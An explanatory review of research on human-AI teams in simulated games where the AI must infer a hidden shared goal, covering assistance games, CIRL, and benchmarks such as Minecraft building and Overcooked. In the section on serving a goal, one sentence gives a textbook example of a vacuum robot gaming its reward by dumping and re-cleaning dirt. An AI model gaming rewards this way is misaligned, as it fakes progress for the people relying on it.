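# Human-AI teams in simulated games where the shared goal must be inferred

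## What a shared but unspecified goal is

In research on human-AI teams with an inferred goal, a person and an AI system play a game together for a joint score, but the AI system starts without a full description of what earns points. It has to work out the goal from what its partner does and says, and be useful in the meantime. The field draws on robotics, decision theory and game theory. Much of it grew out of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want.

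Suppose a person and an AI assistant are building a house together. Both can place and break blocks, but only the person can see the blueprint. They receive the same score, which depends on how closely the house matches the blueprint. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with this setup in a version of the video game Minecraft. After watching a player outline a foundation, the trained assistant would dig it out. When it built the walls too tall and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and broke the rest.

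In the field's vocabulary, the *state* is which blocks stand where on the plot, where the players are and what they carry. An *action* is a single move, such as placing a block, taking a step or doing nothing. The *reward* is what each move adds to the joint score, here plus one for a correct block and minus one for a wrong one. The blueprint serves as the *reward parameters*, written θ (theta), which are the information that determines what the two players are trying to achieve. For a programming task, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, θ could instead be a set of tests that the finished code should pass. A *policy* is a rule that says which action a player takes, or with what probability, given what the player knows. The human's policy can use θ, while the assistant's can use only the state and the history of play.

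The assistant uses that history to update its *belief*, the probabilities it currently assigns to the possible goals. Suppose there are only two possible blueprints, a tower and a bungalow, and the assistant gives each a probability of 0.5. The person puts a second block on top of the first. Someone building the tower would do this nine times in ten, and someone building the bungalow three times in ten. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the observed move under that goal, then rescales the results so they add up to one. The tower gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and the bungalow 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the tower's new probability is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Another upward move would raise it to 0.9. At 0.75, placing a block that belongs only to the tower has an expected reward of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points, although the assistant will be wrong one time in four.

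The arithmetic is easy, but the "nine times in ten" and the "three times in ten" are hard to get right because they describe a person's behavior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which uses a similar example with two target shapes, treats it as a distinctive feature of such games that the assistant's new belief depends on the human's entire policy as well as on the move it has just seen. If a player begins every building with a tall column, whatever the plan, the assistant learns nothing about the plan from seeing that first move.

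### Who knows the goal

Games with a joint score differ in how much each player knows about the scoring at the start. In some, every player knows all of it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified form of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, in which the AI player knew exactly what earned points but didn't know its partner's habits. That gap was enough to make agents that had learned by playing with copies of themselves coordinate poorly with people.

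In the house-building game, only the human knows the goal. Researchers call this an *assistance game*, a cooperative game in which the players share one reward but only the human knows its parameters.

Knowledge of the goal can also be divided among the players. In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) gave three "directors" one side view each of the same Lego structure and had them instruct a fourth person, the only one allowed to touch the blocks. No director could solve the puzzle alone, and none knew which side they were looking at. All four players were people, but the researchers later tested whether language models could track what the group had come to believe in common, using the annotated recordings.

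Some goals are unspecified because nobody has fully formed them. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 interactive AI systems, distinguishes three reasons a person might leave a detail open. They may not care about it, so any reasonable choice will do. They may have a definite answer in mind that they have not conveyed. Or they may have no answer yet, but would accept some proposals and reject others, and make up their mind in the process. An assistant that assumes the person already has an answer in this third case will ask questions they cannot answer.

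Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, built simulated users of this kind. One of them might want a poem with an animal in it, see a draft about a dog, and only then realise that the animal should be a pet. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper* describes an older and much simpler model, the "assistive bandit" of 2019. A person suggests one of several options with unknown payoffs, the assistant picks that option or another, and the person sees the result. According to the main theorem, an assistant that ignores the fact that the person is still learning may keep them from ever finding out what they like.

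A shared goal is unspecified when at least one partner has to discover part of what counts as success. This includes the house, the Lego puzzle and the unfinished poem, but not Overcooked. The poem is a less clear case because Kim and colleagues gave each simulated user a fixed tree of wishes, from vague to specific, which the user could put into words only after the assistant had touched on them. The bandit's payoffs are also fixed. In both games, a true goal exists from the first move, but no player can state it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may form their wishes entirely during the conversation, which would give the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting.

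### Serving a goal without adopting it

Sometimes the goal can simply be written down for the assistant. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who was first author on the paper that introduced assistance games in their present form, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, is in effect a language for specifying goals, and that it works well for labelling images. Other goals are hard to spell out. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again, over and over.

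The machine can also infer the goal by watching. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of someone's behaviour and searches for a reward function that would make the behaviour sensible. In the early to mid 2010s, people in AI alignment had hopes for it. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by the bandit paper's first author, describes the naive plan, which was to collect a huge database of human behaviour, infer from it a reward function that represents human values, and train an AI system to maximise that function.

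*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a problem with robots that learn a reward function by watching people and then adopt it as their own. A robot that learns that people find coffee rewarding in the morning will try to get coffee for itself, which helps no one. The paper instead gives the assistant one fixed aim, to obtain reward for the human, and what the assistant learns changes only its belief about what that requires. The assistant in the house-building game therefore has no preference of its own about houses. When the next player arrives with another blueprint, the assistant keeps the same aim and resets its belief about what to build.

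The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person carries out the task efficiently, as if nobody were there. But making coffee efficiently is a bad way to teach someone else to do it. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are. The robot might ask about the button with the steam symbol, or make a bad pot of coffee under supervision. A passive observer has no use for such explanations, questions or practice. Once the human and the assistant share a score, teaching and learning can both raise it, so the designer does not have to add either as a separate objective.

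An assistant also has to act while it is still learning. A passive learner can collect evidence before deciding anything, but the assistant on the building plot must choose what to do at every step based on its current belief. A wrong block loses a point, and waiting leaves all the work to the person. The assistant's moves also affect what it sees next. If it builds a wall to the wrong height, the person makes a correction it would not have seen by only watching. Inverse reinforcement learning produces an estimate of the reward function, whereas an assistance game calls for a policy that helps, which may work well even with parts of θ still unknown. For example, the assistant can dig a foundation without knowing what the roof looks like.

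### From hidden goals to assistance games

The idea of a hidden goal predates the assistance game. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues published a first version of *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* in 2007 and the fullest early account, under the same title, in 2014. *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) introduced the name "hidden-goal Markov decision process". At the start of each episode, the person picks a goal from a finite list, such as the dishes they might cook or the folders they might open. The assistant sees the world and the person's actions but never the goal, and the two take turns.

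In this model the person is a fixed rule that gives each action a probability, based on the situation and the goal. The rule need not be a good one, and the assistant can estimate it from past behaviour. But the rule never responds to what the assistant believes, so the person is in effect part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the human a second decision-maker who can take the assistant's ignorance into account, and treated the hidden-goal model as a special case. Unlike a fixed rule, a player who shares the score and knows that the assistant is guessing has a reason to teach, and may give up some reward on one move to make later moves go better.

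They called the result cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), though "assistance game" later became the common name. According to the retrospective on the bandit paper, by 2022 the standard way to train an assistant was to fit a reward model to human preferences and optimise a neural network against it. This method had no human acting alongside the assistant and did not explicitly account for the human's uncertainty about their own preferences. In the retrospective's account, assistance games were too hard to apply to large models, and the theory produced few results.

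That seems right as a description of how the industry came to train its assistants, but it looks premature as a verdict on the research. Earlier studies handled fewer than 20 possible goals, while the house-building game of Laidlaw and colleagues has more than 10^400. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a human and an assistant who play an assistance game repeatedly. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the assistance-game framework to language-model assistants that talk with a user and can act in an outside environment.

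### Splitting the problem

The difficulty of the full game is also why researchers keep studying games like Overcooked, in which the AI player knows the goal. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Overcooked study, argued when it came out that assistance games are extremely hard to solve, and that deep reinforcement learning struggles to learn a person's preferences and coordinate with that person at the same time. Researchers who train on the whole problem therefore end up using environments that involve little strategy. Shah proposed working on the two parts separately. Preference learning already had its own simplified setting, in which a system learns from comparisons or demonstrations and no second player acts. Coordination could have one too, if researchers gave the AI player the true reward. A useful assistant needs both skills, since an assistant that has correctly inferred the goal can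 still get in the person's way.

Later results support this diagnosis. Laidlaw and colleagues found that PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan. When the plan was hidden, their first PPO assistant contributed essentially nothing. They explain that it had to learn to predict the goal and act on the prediction at the same time, from a very noisy signal. A reasonable guess can still lose a point, and everything the human does also affects the score. The algorithm that did work separates prediction from action internally, though the game it trains on is not divided that way.

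Despite Shah's argument, the split still has a drawback. In Overcooked the human has no goal to convey, and in recorded demonstrations the human has no partner to convey it to during the task. Neither half therefore includes a player who chooses a move partly for what the assistant will infer from it and then sees the assistant act on that inference. This behaviour is the main thing the 2016 model added to the older one, and it can be observed only in the combined game.

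### Why researchers use games

If researchers studied this with people working on their own projects, they could not check the assistant's guesses. Kim and colleagues built simulated users with recorded wishes because one cannot observe what a user wants at a given moment in natural conversation. Similarly, Ram and colleagues' review coded what each system *takes* the user to want, because a paper's description of a system does not reveal the user's state of mind.

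In a game, the experimenter assigns the goal and therefore knows it. Fern and colleagues tested their assistant with 12 graduate students, who fetched objects such as wood or gold from a grid of 49 rooms. Every room had four doors, and opening one took the player an action. The screen showed the player what to fetch, and after each of the player's moves the assistant, which did not know the target, could open a door. Two versions of the assistant saved 55% and 51% of the actions that a perfect player would have needed alone. The game makes it possible to judge these figures, because opening doors at random would have saved 25% and an assistant that knew the target would have saved 78%. Even that assistant could not have saved 100%, because the player always had to open the first door. For every trial, the software randomly chose a new target and one of the two versions. The researchers later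 tested further methods on simulated players derived from the recorded moves, because testing them with the students would have taken too much of the students' time.

The Lego puzzle shows that a known goal also makes it possible to check whether a group's agreement is correct. A group finishes when all three directors agree that the structure fits their views, but it succeeds only if the structure matches the one the computer generated. Outside a game, people often have only their agreement to judge success by.

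However, the experimenter gives participants a finished goal. Fern's students never had to work out whether they really wanted the gold. The retrospective on the bandit paper calls it "very weird" to assume that people know their own reward function and can act optimally on it. Putting a target on the screen builds in the assumption that people know their goal, but leaves open whether they can pursue it optimally. Some of Fern's students took the same route to the target whichever doors the assistant opened for them.

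## The simulated games and who knows what in them

An assistant's score means little unless the reader knows the rules of the game it played. In the grid of rooms that Fern and colleagues used, an assistant that opened doors at random saved a quarter of the moves. Random actions help less in other games, and in some of them neither player knows the whole goal.

### An early example: hunting ghosts

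Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2011), in *CAPIR*, built an assistant for a game called Collaborative Ghostbuster. A person plays a shepherd in a maze, the assistant plays the shepherd's dog, and they have 300 steps to kill three ghosts. Only the shepherd can shoot, and a shot works only from three steps away. A ghost notices either player at four steps and then runs away nine times in ten. Chasing a ghost alone rarely works, so the dog's job is to come from the other side and cut off the ghost's escape.

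Both players know that all three ghosts have to die, but the dog doesn't know which one the shepherd is after, and the shepherd can change targets at any time. In Fern and Tadepalli's hidden-goal model, on which CAPIR builds, the person instead keeps one goal for the whole episode and could reach it without help.

Planning for all three ghosts at once is expensive, because a state has to record where both players and every ghost are. In a maze with 100 free squares that makes 100^5, or ten billion, states. CAPIR instead solves a separate game for each ghost, with a million states each. The solution gives a value Q to every pair of moves, which is the score the two players can expect if they make those moves and play perfectly afterwards. The dog then assumes that a shepherd chasing ghost *i* chooses a move with probability

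P(human's move | ghost *i*) ∝ exp( max over the dog's moves of Q_i(human's move, dog's move) ).

The shepherd chooses moves according to a Boltzmann model, in which better moves are exponentially more likely but poor ones sometimes occur. The maximum means the shepherd expects the dog to respond as well as possible.

The dog updates its belief in two steps each turn. It first allows for the chance that the shepherd has switched targets, then accounts for the move it has just seen. Suppose the dog is certain that the shepherd is chasing ghost A. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the method with a player who sticks with the current target 80% of the time. If the other 20% is split evenly, the dog's belief before the next move is 0.8 for A and 0.1 each for B and C. The shepherd then makes a move that has probability 0.8 if the target is B and 0.2 if it is A or C. Bayes' rule lowers A to about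 0.62 and raises B to 0.31. After a second such move, B leads with about 0.65. Without the first step of the update, a dog that was once certain could never change its belief. The dog chooses its own move by averaging the Q values over the three ghosts, weighted by its belief.

Twenty graduate students tested the dog by playing each of five levels twice, once with the program controlling it and once with an expert from the research team. The order was random, and the students didn't know which was in control. After each level, they said which dog had been more useful. On the first three levels, they rated the program at least as useful as the expert more than half the time, and finishing times were close.

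On one path in the fourth level, the shepherd could have been heading for any of the three ghosts. The program playing the dog started by treating them as equally likely targets and needed several turns to identify the real one, while the expert identified it sooner. Players who happened to take another path got good help. On the fifth level, which was larger but less ambiguous, teams with the program took only 4.3% longer on average than teams with the expert. Fewer than a third of the ratings on that level preferred the program, but, as before, more than half either preferred it or were ties.

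Counting ties as successes is generous, but the blind comparison kept the students from rating the program lower because it was a program. The fourth level is informative because it made only the inference harder and left the dog's planning unchanged. The researchers also tried a dog that moved at random. The result then depended on luck, and the game often ended only when ghosts walked into dead ends by themselves.

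### Games in which the human knows the goal

Doors, Keys and Gems is a puzzle on a grid. The map has four coloured gems, often behind locked doors, and each door needs a key of the same colour. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses a two-player version in which an assistant can collect keys, hand them to the human and unlock doors. The players take turns and both see the whole map, but only the human knows which gem they need. Their shared aim is to reach that gem in as few actions as possible.

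The human can also speak. In the 30 test puzzles they gave a single instruction, such as a request for a red key when there were several, because a second one would have revealed the goal. The assistant formed a belief about the gem from the human's opening moves and the instruction. It kept that belief fixed while it helped, so it could not learn from the human's reactions to its help.

The same researchers tested their assistant in VirtualHome, a simulator of household chores, with 6 to 12 possible tasks per problem. The best-known game in this simulator, *Watch-And-Help* (2020), also has separate stages for watching and helping. In the first, the assistant watches a human-like program do a chore once and infers the program's goal. In the second, the two work towards that goal together in a new environment.

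The online version, which Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, introduced, drops the demonstration. The assistant has to watch and help at the same time. A goal is a list of objects with numbers and a place, for example two plates, two forks and two wine glasses on the coffee table. There are five kinds of chore:

- setting a table, with 12 possible goals
- loading the dishwasher, with 315
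- stocking the fridge, with 315
- preparing a meal, with 18
- getting snacks, with only one.

The figure of 315 is the number of ways to pick three to seven items from four kinds. There are 661 goals in total. The assistant sees the whole apartment and everything the human does, but nobody even tells it which kind of chore is under way.

The score in this game is the speedup, which is the number of steps the human needs alone divided by the number the team needs, minus one. If a chore takes 100 steps alone and 50 with help, the speedup is 1. Zero means the assistant made no difference, and a negative value means it slowed the human down. Each episode stops after 250 steps.

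The Minecraft Building Assistance Game, from which the house-building example came, is much larger. Its world is a grid of 11×10×10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. On each turn, both players can wait, move in one of six directions, break a block or place one. Laidlaw and colleagues put the number of possible actions at over 20,000. Breaking and placing blocks account for only about 12,000 of these, since there are 1,100 positions and ten block types. The total exceeds 20,000 if it also includes the 11,000 actions for giving blocks to the other player. Those actions are useful only in a version with limited supplies, and the experiments used the version with unlimited blocks. Most actions are impossible at any given moment because a player can reach only nearby blocks.

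The goals are houses that people built in Minecraft for an earlier study, shrunk where necessary to fit a 9×8×8 space. In principle, 10^400 goals are possible, but the collection of houses is far smaller. Laidlaw and colleagues kept some houses out of training to test the assistant on new ones. In the user study, the human saw the house plan on screen as translucent blocks.

The reward uses an edit distance d, the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the current structure into the goal. The formula in the paper is R = d(s′, θ) − d(s, θ), where s is the state before the move, s′ is the state after it, and θ is the goal. This has the wrong sign, because a correct block that reduces the distance from 50 to 49 would earn −1 instead of the +1 that the paper describes. Swapping the two terms fixes it. The error must be a slip in the text, since an assistant trained on the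 printed formula would have learned to move the structure away from the goal.

### Overcooked and its recipes

Players of the original Overcooked-AI don't have to infer the goal. Two cooks act at the same time, and each can move in four directions, wait, or "interact", which picks up, puts down or serves something depending on what the cook is facing. They put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 steps, pour it into a dish and deliver it for 20 points. Carroll and colleagues counted the points after 400 steps in five kitchens. In one of these, Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a later version that adds tomatoes and lets researchers set the orders.

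Both cooks see everything, so each can work out a good plan for the pair, and they fail only if their plans don't fit together. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argued in *OvercookedV2* that this makes the original game a weak test of coordination. They traced most failures between unfamiliar AI partners to situations the agents had never met in training, such as those created by a new partner moving with different timing.

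The new version hides some information from the cooks. Each dish needs a particular combination of three ingredients, which the game draws at random, and a sign in the kitchen shows the current recipe. Each cook sees only what is within a set distance, so the layout can put the sign where only one cook can see it. A correct dish earns points, and researchers can choose to deduct points for a wrong one. Some kitchens have a button that shows the recipe to both cooks for a while, but pressing it carries a penalty. In others there is no button, but the cooks learn when a delivery was correct, so they can work out a signalling system during play.

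A third type, Demo Cook, offers neither. In the simpler of its two layouts, the second cook has to infer the dish from the ingredients that the first one carries and puts in the pot. This is the closest Overcooked comes to an assistance game, and *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) also uses the layout. None of the training methods that Gessler and colleagues tried did well with unfamiliar partners in the new kitchens. Coding agents, however, are language models that write a game-playing program and improve it through test runs. By November 2026, they had the best scores with independently built partners on all six layouts, according to *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026).

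*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar et al., 2026) uses several recipes for a different purpose. Two cooks, who can't talk, can make any of three salads, each of which needs one ingredient from each side of the kitchen, so both have to contribute. Neither cook is assigned a recipe, and the team succeeds with any salad as long as both make the same one. Each cook therefore tries to guess what the other is about to do so that they settle on the same salad, and there is no hidden θ to discover. In a harder variant, some partners can make only some of the salads, and the assistant has to find out which.

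### When nobody sees everything

La Boca is a building game in which each player knows part of the goal. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), people played it with a robot arm at a real table. The players build on a 4×4×4 grid with nine coloured pieces. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side. They take turns placing a piece, removing one or waiting, and they can talk.

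A structure is finished when it matches both pictures and uses all nine pieces. Several structures may match both, so a player who knew the other's picture would still have to work out a solution. Pieces also need support from below. The score rewards completion and deducts points for time, unnecessary corrections and physically impossible moves. Unlike in the Lego puzzle of Zhu and colleagues, both partners build, and each can learn something about the other's picture from the other's moves.

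In the card game Hanabi, everyone knows the goal, which is to play cards of five colours, each in order from one to five, for up to 25 points. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one or use a shared token to give a clue about another player's hand. If someone holds a yellow two and a red five, a clue about red tells them that the second card is red and the first isn't. The team loses one of its lives when someone plays a wrong card. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), a team that ran out of lives kept its points. Clues are scarce, so players have to work out why a partner chose a particular clue at that moment, and experienced groups agree beforehand on what certain clues mean. Hanabi therefore tests whether players can read a partner's intentions, but not whether they can infer a hidden goal.

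The table compares the games. It leaves out the partner's habits, which are unknown whenever the partner is a stranger.

| Game | Possible goals | Who knows the goal | What else is hidden | Order of moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Ghostbuster | Three ghosts, with changes of target | Human knows the current target | Nothing | Simultaneous | Reward for each kill |
| Doors, Keys and Gems | Four gems | Human | Nothing | Turns | Cost of reaching the gem |
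| Online Watch-And-Help | 661 lists of objects and places | Human | Nothing | Simultaneous | Speedup over the human alone |
| Minecraft Building Assistance Game | More than 10^400 structures | Human | Nothing | Simultaneous | +1 or −1 per block action |
| Overcooked-AI (original) | One soup | Both | Nothing | Simultaneous | 20 points per soup |
| OvercookedV2 | Several recipes | Whoever can see the sign | Anything out of view | Simultaneous | Points per correct dish, optional penalty |
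| Three-salad Overcooked | Any of three salads | Nobody; the players settle on one | In one variant, what the partner can make | Simultaneous | Delivery of a salad |
| La Boca | Pairs of pictures | Each player knows one picture | Nothing | Turns | Completion, minus penalties |
| Hanabi | One | Everyone | One's own cards | Turns | Up to 25 points |

### How the rules affect the difficulty

The assistant built by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can consider every goal in turn because there are only four gems. They acknowledge that this stops working once there are too many goals, plans and instructions. The household assistant built by Puig and colleagues keeps 20 guesses about the goal at a time. In Minecraft, even a large sample of goals would cover almost none of the possibilities, so the network built by Laidlaw and colleagues predicts the block type at each position separately.

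A house in Minecraft earns points block by block, so an assistant that is right about the walls still scores for them even if it has no idea about the roof. A gem offers no partial credit, and clearing the way to the wrong one may earn nothing. The jump from 4 possible goals to 10^400 therefore overstates how much harder Minecraft is. The difficulty also depends on how strongly the parts of a goal predict one another. In the household game, a table always gets equal numbers of plates, forks and glasses, so an assistant that sees a second fork can infer that a second plate is needed. The fridge can hold almost any mix, so the assistant can infer little from an apple about how many puddings will follow.

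Some help is useful under several possible goals, or under all of them. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted their game to include such help, such as digging a foundation. In one of the gem puzzles, the human asks the assistant to open a red door, but there are two. One leads to both the blue and the green gem, so it is the safer choice. A household assistant that can't tell which table the human is setting can hand over the plates and let the human carry them. This is sensible, but it makes scores harder to interpret, because an assistant might do well without inferring much. Puig and colleagues checked for this with an assistant that sampled random goals and worked on whatever step most of them shared. It gave little speedup, which suggests that their chores require inference.

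Taking turns makes the assistant's problem easier because it sees the human's latest move before choosing its own and has fewer combinations of moves to plan for. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, this simplification does not rule out the best solution. When both players move at once, the assistant must also predict the human's current move. A wrong prediction can hurt the team's performance even if the goal is clear, as when two cooks block each other in a narrow kitchen.

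Whether one player could succeed alone determines what the team's score measures. People building the Minecraft houses by themselves had completed 95% of the structure after 20 minutes, so an assistant can only save effort or improve the result a little, and it can safely do nothing. In the ghost hunt or the salad kitchen, the team usually fails if one partner is idle. Carroll and colleagues pointed out that mixed teams of people and AI players had done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, but possibly because the AI players were so strong individually. Games that need both players, such as a kitchen where neither cook can serve a soup alone, rule out that explanation.

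## The assistance game and the difficulty of solving it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined the assistance game in 2016, and later papers have kept the definition almost unchanged. It fits most of the games in which only the human knows the goal. It doesn't fit the ghost hunt, because the goal, θ, has to stay the same for a whole game and the shepherd can switch targets.

### The formal definition

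An assistance game has these parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the house-building game |
|---|---|---|
| S | The set of possible states s | Every arrangement of blocks, players and inventories |
| A^H, A^R | The actions open to the human and to the assistant | Wait, move, place a block, break a block |
| P(s′ ∣ s, a^H, a^R) | The probability of the next state s′, given the current state and both actions | How the plot changes when the players act |
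| Θ | The set of possible reward parameters θ | All possible blueprints |
| R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) | The reward that both players receive | +1 for each correct block action, −1 for each wrong one |
| P₀(s, θ) | The probability of each starting state and goal | How often each house comes up |
| γ | The discount factor, between 0 and 1 | How much less a block counts if it comes later |

At the start of each game, a starting state and a goal are drawn at random from the distribution P₀. Both players know P₀, so the assistant knows which goals are common, but only the human sees which goal was drawn. At every step, the players observe the state, act simultaneously, receive the reward and then see each other's actions. In some later versions, the human moves first and the assistant responds.

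The assistant receives the reward but does not observe it. If it did, it could find the blueprint by trial and error, placing a block and checking whether the total reward went up.

The players want to maximise their joint expected return, which depends on the human's policy π_H and the assistant's policy π_R:

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … ]

Here R₁ is the reward from the first step, R₂ from the second, and so on. With γ = 0.99, a correct block placed 100 steps into the game counts for 0.99^100, or about 0.37 points. Without a discount (γ = 1), the rewards in the house-building game add up to the difference between the edit distance at the start and at the end. A house finished early would then score no more than one finished on the last step, and an assistant that only saved time would add nothing to the score.

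The E is the average over everything random in the game, including the goal. A policy can therefore be optimal even if it does badly on a rare house, if it does well enough on common ones to compensate.

### An imagined coordinator

Cooperative games in which players have private information are, in their general form, decentralised POMDPs. They are among the hardest planning problems because each player has to consider everything the others may have seen and how they will interpret it. Such problems are NEXP-complete, and general algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

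An assistance game is easier to solve because the human's only private information is the goal, θ, which never changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to turn the two-player game into a problem with one decision-maker, an imagined coordinator who sees the state and all past actions, as both players do, but doesn't know the goal.

At every step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for each possible goal. The human needs a rule because the right action depends on the goal θ, which the coordinator doesn't know. The human takes the action listed for the true goal. Suppose the goal is a tower or a bungalow, and the human can place a block on top, place one at the side, or wait. One rule is "on top for the tower, at the side for the bungalow", and another is "on top for both". With three actions to choose from for each of two goals,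 there are 3 × 3 = 9 rules.

After the move, the coordinator rules out every goal for which the rule prescribed a different move and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the coordinator gave the first rule and the human places a block on top, the goal must be the tower. Under the second rule, the same move reveals nothing about the goal. The coordinator therefore has to consider both which blocks a rule will put in place and what it will reveal about the goal.

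The coordinator needs to track only the current state and its belief about the goal. Future states and rewards depend on the current state, the goal and the players' later moves, so past moves matter only for what they reveal about the goal, which the belief already captures. The assistant has seen exactly what the coordinator has seen, so it holds the same belief, and the human can work out this belief from the same moves. So there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's moves depend only on the state and its belief, and the human's depend only on the state, that belief and θ.

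The coordinator's problem is a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (s, θ), which has |S| × |Θ| possible values. A game with 1,000 states and 10 goals therefore has 10,000 possible hidden states. In a general decentralised POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include each player's history of observations. A player who can make 5 different observations at each step has almost 10 million possible histories after 10 steps.

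However, with 5 human actions and 10 possible goals, the coordinator must choose among 5^10 = 9,765,625 rules at every step. If the assistant also has 5 actions, there are nearly 49 million combinations of rule and assistant action. An eleventh goal would multiply that number by five. The reduction moves much of the difficulty from the hidden state to the choice of a rule. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the larger set of actions could keep the reduced problem very challenging.

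### Removing the human's rules

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues showed in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that the planner never has to search through these rules. In their kitchen example, the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the assistant doesn't know which. Each can add bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing.

The standard method for such problems, value iteration, works backwards from the end of the game and builds conditional plans for the assistant. One plan might be to prepare meat now, and then to add bread if the human has just added bread, tomatoes if the human has added tomatoes, and nothing if the human has added meat. Because the method works backwards, it has already calculated how good each follow-up is for each goal. A human who wants soup can therefore compare their own moves directly:

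Q(s, a^H; θ) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ ∣ s, a^H, a^R) × V(s′, θ, the assistant's follow-up to a^H)

V is the value of continuing from s′ with that follow-up when the goal is θ. The planner picks the human action with the highest Q for soup, does the same for the sandwich, and drops all other rules. With 5 actions and 10 goals, it calculates 50 values in each world state for a given plan instead of trying almost 10 million rules.

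The method fixes the assistant's responses first, so the planner can choose the human's moves for each goal separately. These choices seem linked, because what the assistant infers from a tomato depends on what the human would have done if they had wanted a sandwich. But once the plan prescribes a response to each ingredient, the best move for soup no longer depends on the best move for a sandwich. The planner uses the belief only afterwards, when it compares complete plans by averaging their values over the goals.

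Malik and colleagues proved that the new method still gives an optimal result and reduces the time and memory needed for each step of value iteration by a factor of |A^H|^|Θ|. In their experiments with two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 394.5 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four recipes, the old method ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes, while the new one finished in 0.16 seconds. Adding ingredients increased the computation more than adding recipes did, because it gives both players more actions. With three ingredients, the new method needed about five seconds, and the old one hadn't finished after two hours.

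The new method also works for a human who makes mistakes. The planner can average over all the human's possible actions, for example with the probabilities of a Boltzmann model, instead of assuming that the human takes the best one. But these probabilities still depend on the Q values, which are computed as if the human knew how the assistant would respond to every move. The model therefore covers a human who makes occasional mistakes, but not one who has misunderstood the assistant.

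*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) reports that the remaining problem is still too slow to solve while a person waits. A planner has to consider the assistant's possible future beliefs, which form a continuous space with another dimension for each extra goal. The paper identifies a class of games, called *action-separable*, that avoid this difficulty. In these games, each goal has at least one human action that indicates only that goal, and taking that action does not reduce the team's reward.

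Its example is a stack of two blocks with two more to add. The target shape has either both remaining blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. A human who wants the first shape has to build at the side. One who wants the second can place either block first, so starting on top is no worse for them. If they always do so, the assistant knows the goal after one move in either case, and the rest of the game is ordinary planning with a known goal. The time needed to find this solution is proportional to |Θ| × |A^H| × |A^R|, which is only eight combinations here.

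This class is narrow because each goal must have its own signal, so the human needs at least as many actions as there are goals. A game with 5 human actions and 10 goals falls outside it, and so does Minecraft, with its 10^400 goals.

### Optimal pairs and best responses

All of these methods look for an optimal pair of policies, which is the best the two players could do if they agreed on everything before the human learned the goal. In practice the designer can program only the assistant, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that programming both players in this way is "clearly infeasible in reality".

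An optimal policy can fail with a partner who follows a different optimal policy. Suppose the human can raise the left or the right hand, and the assistant then builds a tower or a bungalow. Both goals are equally likely, and the players get one point if the building is right. They succeed every time if both take the left hand to mean a tower, or if both take it to mean a bungalow. If they use different codes, they fail every time, whereas an assistant that ignored the human would be right half the time.

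The alternative is to take the human's policy as given and look for a *best response*, the assistant policy with the highest J against it. Laidlaw and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and others with showing that this is a single-agent POMDP. The hidden state is again the pair (s, θ), but the human is now part of the environment, as in the older hidden-goal model. The planner doesn't have to choose a rule for the human, so if the assistant has 5 actions, the planner has 5 options per step. The AssistanceZero algorithm looks for an approximate solution to such a problem, with a trained human model as the fixed policy.

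A POMDP can still be very hard to solve, and how much the solution helps a real person depends on how closely the fixed human policy resembles that person's behavior. The policy also has to depend on everything the human responds to. Laidlaw and colleagues let it depend only on the state and the goal, and cite the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. But in the 2016 result, the policy also depends on the assistant's belief. People who have already made their goal clear can stop signalling it and work on the task. A policy that doesn't depend on the assistant's belief can make this switch only if the state happens to show that the assistant has understood the goal.

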